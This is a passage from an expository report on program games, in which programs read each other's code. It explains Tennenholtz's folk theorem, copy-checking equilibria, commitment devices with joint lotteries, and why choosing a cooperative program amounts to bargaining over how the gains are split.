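# How gains are divided between programs that read each other's code: what the program-equilibrium folk theorem leaves open

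## What is a game between programs that read each other, and what gains are there to divide?

In a program game, people or organisations each submit a computer program that reads the other programs' code and then outputs an action. The study of these games is called open-source game theory. Its best-known finding is that programs can cooperate where players who choose their actions directly would not. Cooperation can leave everyone better off, but there are usually several ways to cooperate, and the one that is best for one party is rarely best for another. Showing that cooperation is possible therefore leaves open how the parties divide the gains.

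### The base game

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, whatever the player cares about. Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. They compare mixed strategies by expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

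This report uses the Prisoner's Dilemma as its example throughout. In a version by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space for public use. Both do better if both open their space than if neither does. But each does best by keeping their own space closed while the other's is open, and worst in the reverse case. Here "cooperate" means opening the space, "defect" means keeping it closed, and the players are A and B. The table lists A's payoff first.

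| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for A in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating. It is therefore also better when A is unsure what B will do, since if B cooperates with probability *q*, A expects 3*q* from cooperating and 1 + 4*q* from defecting. The same is true for B, so both players defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

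Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

### Programs in place of actions

A program game keeps the actions and payoffs of this base game, but each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. The players submit simultaneously, so neither sees the other's program before choosing their own. A computer then runs each program with the other's text as input, and the two outputs are the actions in the base game. The payoffs go to the principals, the people or organisations that submitted the programs.

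*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines run(*x*, *y*) as the action that program *x* outputs when it reads program *y*. If A submits *x* and B submits *y*, A plays run(*x*, *y*), B plays run(*y*, *x*), and each player receives the payoff that the base game assigns to that pair of actions. The result is an ordinary game in which each player's choice is a program, so the definition of Nash equilibrium applies unchanged. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs in which no player can gain by changing only its own program.

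Some programs ignore what they read. If both players submit "always defect", they are in a program equilibrium, since nothing does better than defecting against a program that will defect regardless. The bad outcome of the base game thus survives. What changes is that it now has company. Consider this program:

> If the other program's text is identical to this program's text, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

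When both players submit it, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If A submits any other program while B keeps this one, the texts no longer match, so B's program defects and A gets at most 1. A would lose at least 2 by switching, and the same holds for B, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium.

In the base game, defecting is still better for A if B's action is held fixed. But A now chooses a program, and B's action depends on that program's text. A cannot submit a program that defects while B's program cooperates.

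A program can recognise an exact copy of itself without containing a complete copy of its own code, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed how. The program consists of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. It checks that the other program opens with the quoted text and that the remainder is that same text in quotation marks, so only an exact copy passes. Howard printed a working 37-line version in BASIC. Many later authors skip this construction and give each program access to its own code.

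Comparing texts also always gives an answer, while rules that refer to the other side's behaviour may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example in which one player adopts the rule "do the same as the other" and the second adopts "do the opposite of the other", so no pair of actions satisfies both rules. Computer programs run into the same problem when each tries to predict the other by simulating it. Each simulation contains a further simulation, so the programs never stop and neither reaches a decision.

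A program that never outputs an action leaves the payoffs undefined, so the theory needs a rule to prevent this. Howard required an answer within a fixed time or number of steps. Tennenholtz used a programming language without loops, in which every path through a program ends in an action. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) mentions another solution, which is to treat a failure to halt as a default action such as defection. The choice between these rules matters little for the division of gains, and from here on we assume that all programs halt.

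### Where the idea came from

The economist R. Preston McAfee was the first to describe the self-recognising program, in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard found it independently and learned of McAfee's paper only just before the 1988 article went to print. Howard took the general idea from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number encodes a program's full text.

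Howard imagined a tournament in which every program meets every other program once. The payoffs were slightly different from those above: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. With five copies of the self-recognising program and five programs that always defect, each defector gets 9 points from its nine matches. Each self-recogniser gets 13, because it earns 2 instead of 1 in the four matches against its own kind. Howard also saw that adding a few extra spaces to one line, and adjusting the stored copy to match, produces a program that cooperates with its own copies but not with the original, although the two don't differ in substance.

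Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Tennenholtz in 2004 extended the construction from the Prisoner's Dilemma to games in general. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz with formalizing it, which seems fair if McAfee is credited too. Tennenholtz had internet commerce in mind in *Program Equilibrium*. eBay users already let simple software agents bid for them according to their instructions. If several such agents run on one computer, each is both a set of instructions and a file that the others can open and compare. Tennenholtz traced this double role to John von Neumann's work on computer design in the 1940s.

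For a long time, theorists wrote all the programs in this literature by hand, to prove results. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) instead had language models write Python programs to play ten-round matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before writing a new program, each model could inspect the code its opponent had used in the previous match. The paper points out that such an agent acts for a particular principal, and that simple generosity would serve the principal badly, since an agent negotiating a contract should not settle for the midpoint if a better deal is available. It therefore matters to the principal which cooperative outcome the agent reaches, as well as whether it reaches one.

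### How much there is to divide

What the players can divide depends on what each can count on if the other tries to hurt it. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if B cooperates with probability *q*, A's best response is to defect, which gives A an expected payoff of 1 + 4*q*. B minimizes this by defecting for certain (*q* = 0), so A's minimax payoff is 1. By symmetry, B's is also 1.

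An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least its minimax payoff. No program equilibrium can give a player less. In this game a player can get at least 1 by submitting "always defect", whatever the other program does, so a player getting less than 1 would switch to that program.

The base game sets the upper limit. Feasible payoffs are the average payoffs that the players can produce by randomising. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) distinguishes between players who randomise independently and players who draw their actions from a joint lottery, in which case the payoffs are feasible "with correlation". A joint lottery can make more payoffs feasible. If a lone defector got 7 instead of 5, the players could toss one coin to decide who defects and who cooperates, and each would average 3.5, more than the 3 from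 mutual cooperation. In the running example, where a lone defector gets 5, the same coin toss yields only 2.5 each. A joint lottery adds nothing there, because independent randomising already reaches every point of the four-sided figure whose corners are (1, 1), (5, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 5), with A's payoff written first.

Inside that figure there is always some other feasible outcome that both players prefer. This stops being true along the two edges that meet at (3, 3). These edges form the efficient frontier, the feasible outcomes at which no player can gain without another losing. Along one edge A always cooperates while B cooperates with probability *q*. The payoffs are:

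- A gets 3 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, which averages 3*q*.
- B gets 3 with probability *q* and 5 otherwise, which averages 3*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 2*q*.

At *q* = 1 this is mutual cooperation. As *q* falls, A loses 1.5 points for every point B gains. A will not accept less than 1, so 3*q* must be at least 1 and *q* at least 1/3. At that limit B gets 5 − 2/3, or about 4.33. The other edge is the mirror image, with B always cooperating and A sometimes defecting. The outcome (0, 5) is also on the frontier, but it is not individually rational, because A can get at least 1 by defecting, whatever B does.

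What remains is a bent line from (1, 4.33) through (3, 3) to (4.33, 1). Each point on it is a split, one way of dividing the surplus, where the surplus is what the players gain above their minimax payoffs. Five of the splits are:

| A cooperates with probability | B cooperates with probability | Payoffs (A, B) | Surplus (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1, 4.33 | 0, 3.33 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 2, 3.67 | 1, 2.67 |
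| 1 | 1 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 3.67, 2 | 2.67, 1 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 4.33, 1 | 3.33, 0 |

Every split strictly between the two ends leaves both players better off than mutual defection. Both players therefore want to reach this line, but any move along it makes one better off and the other worse off.

### Why "equal" needs a convention

Tennenholtz proved that each of these splits is the outcome of some program equilibrium, so equilibrium alone does not pick one out. The equal numbers in (3, 3) do not settle the choice by themselves, because they do not show that the players get the same amount. Each player's payoffs rank only that player's own prospects, and nothing in the definition of a game makes one unit for A worth as much as one unit for B. The Prisoner's Dilemma needs no such comparison. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each condition that creates the dilemma compares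 a player's payoffs only with that player's other payoffs.

Doubling all of B's payoffs, for instance, changes neither B's preferences, including those between gambles, nor the game's equilibria. Mutual cooperation now gives (3, 6). If "equal" means equal numbers, the equal split moves to the point where B always cooperates and A cooperates with probability 5/8. The payoffs there are (3.75, 3.75) on the new scale and (3.75, 1.875) on the old one. If "equal" means equal surplus, A cooperates with probability 3/4 instead. The same two principals, with the same preferences, would therefore receive different "equal" divisions depending on how someone chose to write down B's payoffs.

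One can define equality so that it does not depend on the scale of the payoffs, for example by giving each player the same fraction of the largest surplus it could get from any split. At (3, 3) each player gets 2 out of a possible 3.33, or 60 per cent, and doubling B's payoffs does not change that fraction. This is also a convention that the players would have to share. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, symmetry is a further reason to choose mutual cooperation, because the two positions are the same and (3, 3) is the only split that treats them alike. Most games are not symmetric, so this reason does not apply to them.

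## How does the folk theorem make almost every split an equilibrium?

The self-recognising program's threat to defect against any other text does not depend on what two copies do when they meet, so a programmer can keep the threat and change the outcome it protects. Tennenholtz built a general theorem on this idea, for any game with finitely many players and actions:

> A list of payoffs, one for each player, is the outcome of some program equilibrium if and only if it is individually rational and feasible without correlation.

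"Without correlation" means the players randomise independently. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems because the first one, about repeated games, circulated among them before anyone published it.

### The proof

Tennenholtz wrote out only the half of the proof that builds an equilibrium for each outcome. The other half, which shows that no other outcomes are equilibria, is short when there are two players. Suppose that A's and B's programs are in equilibrium. Each program reads the other's text and outputs a mixed strategy, and the computer then draws the two actions separately. The players could have produced the same payoffs by randomising independently, so the payoffs are feasible.

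Equilibrium payoffs are also individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least its minimax payoff. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player in a two-player game has a mixed strategy that secures at least this payoff whatever the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that strategy is to defect. If A were getting less than its minimax payoff, A could gain by submitting a program that ignores B's text and plays the safe strategy, because A would then get at least its minimax payoff however B's program reacted to the new text. The original programs would therefore not be in equilibrium.

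For the other direction, choose any target that meets both conditions. The players can reach it if both submit the same program, which works as follows:

1. The program stores the target, as one mixed strategy for A and one for B.
2. It also stores two punishments: the mixed strategy with which B can hold A to A's minimax payoff, and the one with which A can hold B to B's.
3. It compares the other program's text with its own.
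4. If the texts differ, it plays the punishment against the other player and stops.
5. If the texts match, it plays its own player's part of the target.

The two copies may have to act differently, for example when A should always cooperate and B only some of the time. Tennenholtz's programming language therefore includes the term MY INDEX, which stands for the number of the player who submitted the program. Without it, two copies would always play the same mixed strategy, and the only split they could produce in the Prisoner's Dilemma would be (3, 3).

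If both players submit this program, the texts match and the players get the target payoffs. If A submits any other program, B's program plays the punishment, and A gets at most its minimax payoff. The target gives A at least that much, so A cannot gain by switching. The same is true for B, so the target payoffs are an equilibrium outcome.

Submitting nonsense is no way out, because Tennenholtz assigns a very low payoff to any player whose program breaks the rules of the language.

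### A split of 2 and 3.67

Take the split (2, 3.67), at which A always cooperates and B cooperates with probability *q* = 2/3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the punishment is the same for both players, so the program is short:

> If the other program's text is identical to this program's text, then cooperate if A submitted this program, and cooperate with probability 2/3 if B submitted it. Otherwise, defect.

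Each player would gain by defecting if the other's behaviour were fixed. Since B cooperates two-thirds of the time, A would get 1 + 4*q*, or about 3.67, instead of 2. B would get 5 instead of 3.67. But to defect, a player has to submit a different text, which lowers that player's payoff to at most 1. A would therefore lose at least 1, and B at least 2.67.

These losses equal the two players' surpluses, so a player that receives less from a split loses less by abandoning it. At *q* = 1/3, A's payoff is 1 and A loses nothing by switching to "always defect". The programs are still in equilibrium, because the definition requires only that no player can gain by switching.

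B's part of the split is to cooperate with probability two thirds, and A can check this in a program game because the probability is written in B's program. A's program compares the text, and the computer makes the draw.

### What "almost any" leaves out

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem rules out only the last third of each edge of the efficient frontier, where one player gets less than 1. Two-thirds of the area of the four-sided figure of feasible outcomes is individually rational, and every point in that part is the outcome of some program equilibrium.

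Most of those points are inefficient. For instance, if both players cooperate with probability 0.38, each gets 2 on average. A copy-checking program that targets this outcome is in equilibrium with itself, although both players would prefer (3, 3). The theorem therefore does not guarantee that programs will cooperate at all, let alone well.

Computers also have to round probabilities, and Tennenholtz notes that a machine with *k* binary digits can represent them only to within 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. With ten digits, the closest value to 2/3 is 683/1024, which changes the payoffs from (2, 3.667) to about (2.001, 3.666), so rounding hardly affects the division. The requirement that players randomise independently matters much more, although this effect is not visible in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

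### Splits that need a joint lottery

In some games, players who randomise independently cannot reach any efficient split. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example called a game with fighting options. A trend-setter and a copier compete for a prize, and each can fight for it in one of two styles or relinquish it. The table lists the trend-setter's payoff first.

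| | Copier fights in style 1 | Copier fights in style 2 | Copier relinquishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trend-setter fights in style 1** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend-setter fights in style 2** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend-setter relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

When both fight, the copier wants to match the trend-setter's style and the trend-setter wants to differ. Either player can hold the other to an average of 2 by fighting and choosing a style by coin toss, because the other then gets 1 or 3 with equal probability. Each player's minimax payoff is therefore 2.

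The two payoffs add up to 10 when exactly one player fights, to 4 when both fight and to 0 when neither does. Suppose that each player independently fights with probability *f*, choosing the style by a coin toss. Both fight with probability *f*², which is worth 2 to each. A given player fights alone with probability *f*(1 − *f*), which is worth 10 to that player. Each player's expected payoff is

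2*f*² + 10*f*(1 − *f*) = 10*f* − 8*f*².

This is highest at *f* = 5/8, where each player gets 3.125. Even then, both players fight 39 per cent of the time and neither does 14 per cent of the time, so they waste some of the prize more than half the time.

If the players randomise independently, they avoid all waste only when one fights for certain and the other relinquishes for certain. The first then gets 10 and the second gets 0, but the second could get 2 by fighting. If a single fair coin decided who fights, each player would get 5 on average. A weighted coin could produce any other division of the 10, and the divisions from (2, 8) to (8, 2) are individually rational. These are all the splits of the game, and Tennenholtz's theorem covers none of them.

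The players need both a joint lottery and something that makes them obey it. With a coin flip alone, the player assigned to relinquish would fight anyway, because fighting gives a higher payoff than relinquishing whatever the other player does.

If the programs have shared randomness, meaning random numbers that all of them can see, the copy-checking program needs only a small change. When the texts match, each copy looks up the same number and plays its part of the action pair that the number selects. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, point out that the players don't need a trusted third party for this, since they could agree to use a natural source of randomness. Kalai and colleagues showed that two players can do without an outside source.

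### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues worked with commitment devices, a broader category than programs. A device is anything a player can choose in advance that fixes the player's action in response to the other player's device. In one of their examples, each side in a divorce may hire a lawyer of a known type. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If the payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is an equilibrium for both sides to hire flexible lawyers. There is no circular dependence between the lawyers' actions, because each lawyer responds to the other's type and not to the other's action.

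For their general theorem they used devices with three parts:

- a joint lottery, which gives a probability for each pair of actions
- a number between 0 and 1
- a fallback action

If the two devices name different lotteries, each player takes their fallback action. If they name the same lottery, the fractional part of the sum of the two numbers determines the pair of actions. In the game with fighting options, the lottery for (5, 5) could have the trend-setter fight and the copier relinquish when the fraction is below 0.5, and the reverse when it is 0.5 or above. If the trend-setter's number is 0.7 and the copier's is 0.6, the sum is 1.3, the fraction is 0.3, and the trend-setter fights.

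In equilibrium, both players name this lottery. Each picks its number at random, with every value equally likely, and tosses a coin to decide which fighting style to name as its fallback. The trend-setter could then try to change three things.

The first is its number. Suppose it chooses 0.7. The fraction falls below 0.5 exactly when the copier's number lies between 0.3 and 0.8, which happens half the time. Any other choice gives the same chance, because the numbers from 0 to 1 wrap around like positions on a clock face, and turning a randomly placed hand by a fixed amount leaves its position just as random. So neither player can bias the draw as long as the other chooses its number at random. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery.

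If the trend-setter names a different lottery, such as one that lets it fight 80 per cent of the time, the lotteries no longer match. The copier then falls back on fighting in a random style, so the trend-setter gets at most 2 instead of 5. Changing only the fallback action has no effect, since fallbacks are used only after a mismatch.

The same construction works for any finite two-player game and any individually rational joint lottery. Each player draws its fallback from the mixed strategy that holds the other to its minimax payoff. This result, the commitment folk theorem, covers every payoff that is individually rational and feasible with correlation, including those that Tennenholtz's version left out.

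These devices achieve more than Tennenholtz's programs, even though each device selects only a definite action, while a program can output a mixed strategy. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to Tennenholtz considering only equilibria in which each player submits one definite program. They let players randomise over which device to submit, and the random numbers inside the devices make the joint lottery possible.

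Randomising in advance, however, means that the number and the fallback style are already fixed when the devices meet, so a device that could read them could exploit them. If the trend-setter could use a device that read the copier's number before setting its own, it would win the prize every time. If the device could read the copier's fallback style, the trend-setter could name a different lottery, fight in the opposite style and get 3 instead of 2. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by leaving such devices out of the set from which the players choose, but programs that can read everything would need some other protection.

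The paper describes a fair lottery for ordinary contracts. Each party submits a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2, and the contract gives a disputed item to one party if the numbers match and to the other if they differ. A party who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability has an even chance of getting the item, whatever the other side does. Cryptography can replace the envelope. Each party openly submits a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, depending on its choice. Nobody else can feasibly work out how many primes were used, but the party who built the number can prove it later by revealing the factors.

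### One set of devices for every split

In the theorem, a single set of devices supports all the equilibria of a given game. In the game with fighting options, the equilibria that yield (8, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 8) use the same devices and the same rule for combining them, and differ only in the lottery that both players name. A good system of commitments can therefore make every efficient split available without favouring any, though Kalai and colleagues remark that the players then need a high degree of coordination.

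Commitment is also voluntary, because each player can submit a device that names no lottery and plays an action of the player's choice. The other player's device cannot detect which action that is. Declining to commit does not improve a player's bargaining position, however. If the trend-setter declines while the copier keeps its equilibrium device, the copier fights in a random style and the trend-setter gets at most 2. If both decline, they play the original game, and both fight.

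An exact version of the theorem usually needs infinitely many devices. For games whose payoffs are fractions or whole numbers, Kalai and colleagues show that finitely many are enough only if the individually rational outcomes form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they form a kite, so no finite set of devices covers them all. This matters little in practice, because finitely many devices are enough if the players accept lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of 1/*n*. The length of the numbers the players submit then grows only with the logarithm of *n*. The lottery for (5, 5) needs just *n* = 2, so each player in effect tosses one coin.

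### More than two players

With more than two players, a program also has to identify who deviated. Tennenholtz's program stores a punishment strategy for each player to use against each other player, so three players need three target strategies and six punishments. The program compares its text with each of the others in turn, and if one differs, it plays its part of the punishment against that player. If several differ, it punishes the first one it finds. This does not affect the proof, because an equilibrium only has to withstand one player deviating at a time.

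A larger change is that correlated punishment can lower the minimax payoff itself. Suppose that A and B each show heads or tails while C bets on one of the two. C gets 0 if A and B both show the face that C did not bet on, and 1 otherwise. If A and B must randomise independently, they hurt C most by each tossing a coin. Both coins then show the wrong face a quarter of the time, so C expects 0.75. If A and B can toss one coin together, out of C's sight, they show the wrong face half the time, and C expects only 0.5. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that this can happen whenever there are at least three players.

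An outcome that gives C 0.6 is therefore not a program equilibrium under Tennenholtz's rules. His language lets programs test only whether the submitted texts are identical. Once C submits a different text from A and B, their mixed strategies no longer depend on the rest of C's program, and C can secure 0.75 by choosing the best reply. Kalai and colleagues extend their theorem to any number of players by letting the punishers jointly control a lottery. This lowers C's guaranteed payoff to 0.5, so an outcome that gives C 0.6 becomes an equilibrium as long as it is feasible. Joint lotteries widen the range of possible divisions because they make more outcomes feasible and let a group threaten each of its members more severely.

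### Comparison with repeated games

The original folk theorem reaches the same range of payoffs without any reading of code. The players repeat the base game indefinitely and play their parts of a target until someone deviates, after which the others hold that player to its minimax payoff permanently. Fudenberg and Maskin state the condition that the players must care enough about the future. Suppose that each round counts δ times as much as the one before, and that a public lottery decides in each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma whether B is to cooperate. When both are to cooperate, A can gain 2 at once by defecting, but then loses its surplus *s* in every later round. Cooperating is worthwhile for A if δ is at least 2/(2 + *s*). This threshold is 1/2 for (3, 3), where A's surplus is 2, 2/3 for (2, 3.67), and about 0.95 for a split that leaves A a surplus of only 0.1. Under this scheme,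 the most lopsided splits are therefore not equilibria for a given δ. Programs that read each other's code avoid this limit because they punish a deviation in the same round. Repetition does, however, let players who lack a joint lottery approximate one by taking turns.

### When players have private information

Commitments can also work when players don't know each other's payoffs, partly because the choice of a device can itself convey information. Kalai and colleagues imagine a treasure that is equally likely to be in any of three places. One player lives at the first place and another at the second. Each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home, and it takes both of them to dig. If they cannot communicate, they find it at most two-thirds of the time. They can do better if each has two devices. The stubborn device sends its player home. The flexible device sends its player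 to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if the other device is also flexible. If each player chooses the stubborn device exactly when the treasure is at their own home, they always meet in the right place.

The players in that example want the same thing. When they don't, a player may prefer to misrepresent what it knows. Forges (2013) proved the general result in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*. A player's type is whatever it knows privately, such as its own strength or preferences. The equilibrium payoffs are those that are feasible, incentive compatible, and give every player, once it knows its own type, at least what the others can hold it to. Incentive compatible means that no player could gain by passing itself off as another type. Here too, one set of devices supports all the equilibria.

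The third condition rules out some divisions and weakens the parallel with repeated games. Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, studied infinitely repeated games in which players know their own payoffs but not the others', and in which the harshest punishment for a player does not depend on that player's type. When the players do not discount the future, every equilibrium payoff of such a game satisfies Forges's three conditions, but a payoff can satisfy the conditions without being an equilibrium payoff of the repeated game. Some games about contributing to a public good have no equilibrium at all when repeated this way.

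DiGiovanni and Clifton removed the third condition by letting devices verifiably disclose a player's type and make that disclosure conditional on the other player's device. In equilibrium, the players reveal their types to each other and play the target. A player who submits a different device doesn't learn the other player's type and receives the punishment. Players can no longer lie about their types, so incentive compatibility isn't needed, and every feasible payoff that meets the individual-rationality condition is an equilibrium payoff.

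They illustrate the difference with two countries disputing territory, and analyse the example most fully in an earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022). Country 1 proposes a division, and if country 2 rejects it, they go to war. Suppose the territory is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and country 2 would win with probability 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A strong country 2 expects 0.5 from war and a weak one 0.2. If country 1 thinks there is only a one in five chance that country 2 is strong, its best offer is 0.2. A strong country 2 rejects this, and the war destroys 0.2 that the countries could have shared.

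A strong country 2 would like to prove its strength, but the inspectors who confirm it would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 would then attack. With a conditional device, country 2 can admit the inspectors only if country 1 has committed not to attack and to offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning. A strong country 2 then gets 0.6 and a weak one 0.3. Forges's theorem excludes this outcome, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong if it could.

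Peace with a strong country 2 saves 0.2 compared with war, and this arrangement gives each country half of that saving. In another equilibrium, the countries use devices under which country 1 offers 0.5 to a strong opponent and 0.2 to a weak one. Country 2 then gets no more than it expects from war, and country 1 keeps the entire saving.

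## Why is choosing a cooperative program the same as choosing a split?

In the territorial dispute, a country that wants peace has to submit a device that also specifies a share. Similarly, players who want to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma have to submit programs that also specify a split of the gains.

### From equilibria to splits

Players who choose an efficient program equilibrium also choose a split, and they can choose any split this way. Their programs determine each player's expected payoff, so the equilibrium has exactly one payoff point. That point is a split because it lies on the efficient frontier and, as in every program equilibrium, gives each player at least its minimax payoff. Conversely, Tennenholtz's theorem shows that an equilibrium exists for every split of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and shared randomness extends this to games whose splits need a joint lottery.

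Tennenholtz's general program, as published, has a placeholder for the target. A programmer must replace it with constant probabilities before the program can run, so every finished version fixes a split.

Many different equilibria lead to the same split. Howard's extra spaces, for example, gave two programs that differ in text but are designed to reach the same outcome. Other programs identify a cooperative partner by proving how it will behave, and Oesterheld notes that several of these cooperate with each other even though their texts differ.

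Choosing a program therefore means choosing both a wording and a target. The players have no reason to disagree about the wording, since each gets the same payoff whichever text they share. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this a pure coordination problem, in which there are several efficient equilibria and the players don't mind which one they reach. Choosing the target is a bargaining problem, because the efficient equilibria are different ways of sharing a surplus and the players prefer different ones.

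### Three programs for one dilemma

Suppose that A and B each consider three copy-checking programs. All three defect against any text but their own, and they differ only in their targets:

- High-A aims at (3.67, 2). B always cooperates and A cooperates with probability 2/3.
- Middle aims at (3, 3). Both always cooperate.
- High-B aims at (2, 3.67). A always cooperates and B cooperates with probability 2/3.

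If the players choose different programs, the texts don't match, both programs defect, and each player gets 1. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B submits High-A | B submits Middle | B submits High-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A submits High-A** | 3.67, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A submits Middle** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A submits High-B** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 3.67 |

Each cell on the diagonal is a program equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets at most 1. The other six cells are not equilibria, because either player could gain by switching to the program the other has submitted.

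A ranks the diagonal cells from top left to bottom right, and B ranks them in the reverse order. Both prefer any of the three to a mismatch. In the base game, defecting was better for A whatever B did. Here, A does best by submitting the same program as B, so no single program is best whatever B does. Neither player gains by cheating any more, but they now have to agree on which program to submit.

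The players can fail to coordinate even when neither is greedy. In the bottom-left cell, each player submits the program that favours the other, and each gets 1.

Demski (2020), in *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, made the same point about cooperation generally. In a Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone, so hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both equilibria. Demski argued that most apparent Prisoner's Dilemmas are like this in practice, because cooperation can be enforced through repeated play, reputation, contracts or, in the extreme case, access to each other's source code. But there is usually more than one way to cooperate, and the players prefer different ones.

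Demski models the resulting problem as two friends choosing between two pubs. Alice and Bob get 20 and 10 if they meet at Alice's favourite, and 10 and 20 if they meet at Bob's. They get only 2 each if they both go to their own favourite, and 1 each if they both go to the other's. The same kind of conflict arises in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Alice could cooperate only two-thirds of the time and threaten never to cooperate again unless Bob always does. Alice would then average 2⅓ and Bob 1⅓, which is still better for Bob than the 1 he gets from mutual defection. But if Bob makes a similar threat in favour of a different outcome, both end up defecting. Demski concluded that "most collective action problems are bargaining problems".

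A reader who reviewed the post tried this on five textbook examples of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Climate negotiations, personal relationships and the nuclear arms race fitted well. Doping in sport fitted once the reviewer considered negotiations over who should police it. Competitive advertising did not fit, because competition rules limit what rival companies may say to each other. Five examples are a small test, but they suggest that the pub game describes a dilemma best when the parties can talk.

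In the program game in the table above, a player who tries for a good equilibrium and fails does no worse than one who plays safe, because a mismatch gives each player the same 1 as "always defect". Demski assumed that trying is risky, since a player who tries alone may do worse than one who plays safe. Some base games do carry that risk. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* describes two countries that both want to annex an oil-rich desert. If either sends its army to demand the land, the other's best reply is to yield and defend its own borders. A copy-checking program would therefore punish a mismatch by sending the army, and two mismatched programs would start a war that is worse for both countries than yielding.

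Oesterheld and Conitzer remark that copy-checking is harder to apply to the desert than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the obvious instruction is to cooperate with copies. The table suggests that the games differ less than this implies. The Prisoner's Dilemma also has many efficient outcomes over which the players disagree, but its symmetry makes one of them stand out.

### Why the equilibrium test cannot choose

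The equilibrium test covers only switches by one player at a time. Suppose both players have submitted High-B. A would rather have 3 than 2, but if A switches to Middle while B's program stays the same, A gets 1. They would reach (3, 3) only if both switched, and B would refuse because B would get 0.67 less.

The test thus takes B's program as given, but the players must choose between splits before either knows what the other will submit. Each can choose sensibly and they can still fail to reach the same equilibrium. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, call this failure miscoordination and point out that earlier work on program games had studied the equilibria but not this failure. They illustrate it with two people whose AI assistants are arranging a meeting. If both assistants pick slot 1, the first person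 gets 3 and the second gets 1. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, slot 3 gives each person 1, and if the assistants pick different slots, each person gets 0.

Suppose that the first person expects to face this program:

> If the other program is "always slot 1", choose slot 1. Otherwise, choose slot 2.

The first person might reasonably expect the second to submit a program that chooses slot 2 unless the opposing program always chooses slot 1. The best reply to that program is "always slot 1", which earns the full 3. The second person reasons the same way and submits "always slot 2", so the meeting does not take place. The two submitted programs belong to different efficient equilibria.

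Choosing programs at random can also be an equilibrium. In the three-program table, suppose that A submits High-A with probability 8/15, Middle with probability 4/15 and High-B with probability 3/15, and that B does the same with High-A and High-B exchanged. A then gains 2.67 above the mismatch payoff with probability 3/15 by submitting High-A, 2 with probability 4/15 by submitting Middle, and 1 with probability 8/15 by submitting High-B. Each program gives A an average gain of 8/15, so A cannot do better by changing the odds. The same is true for B, so this is an equilibrium. The programs match only 28 per cent of the time, and each player averages about 1.53, which is less than either would get in the worst of the three matching cells.

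### Contracts that both parties have to sign

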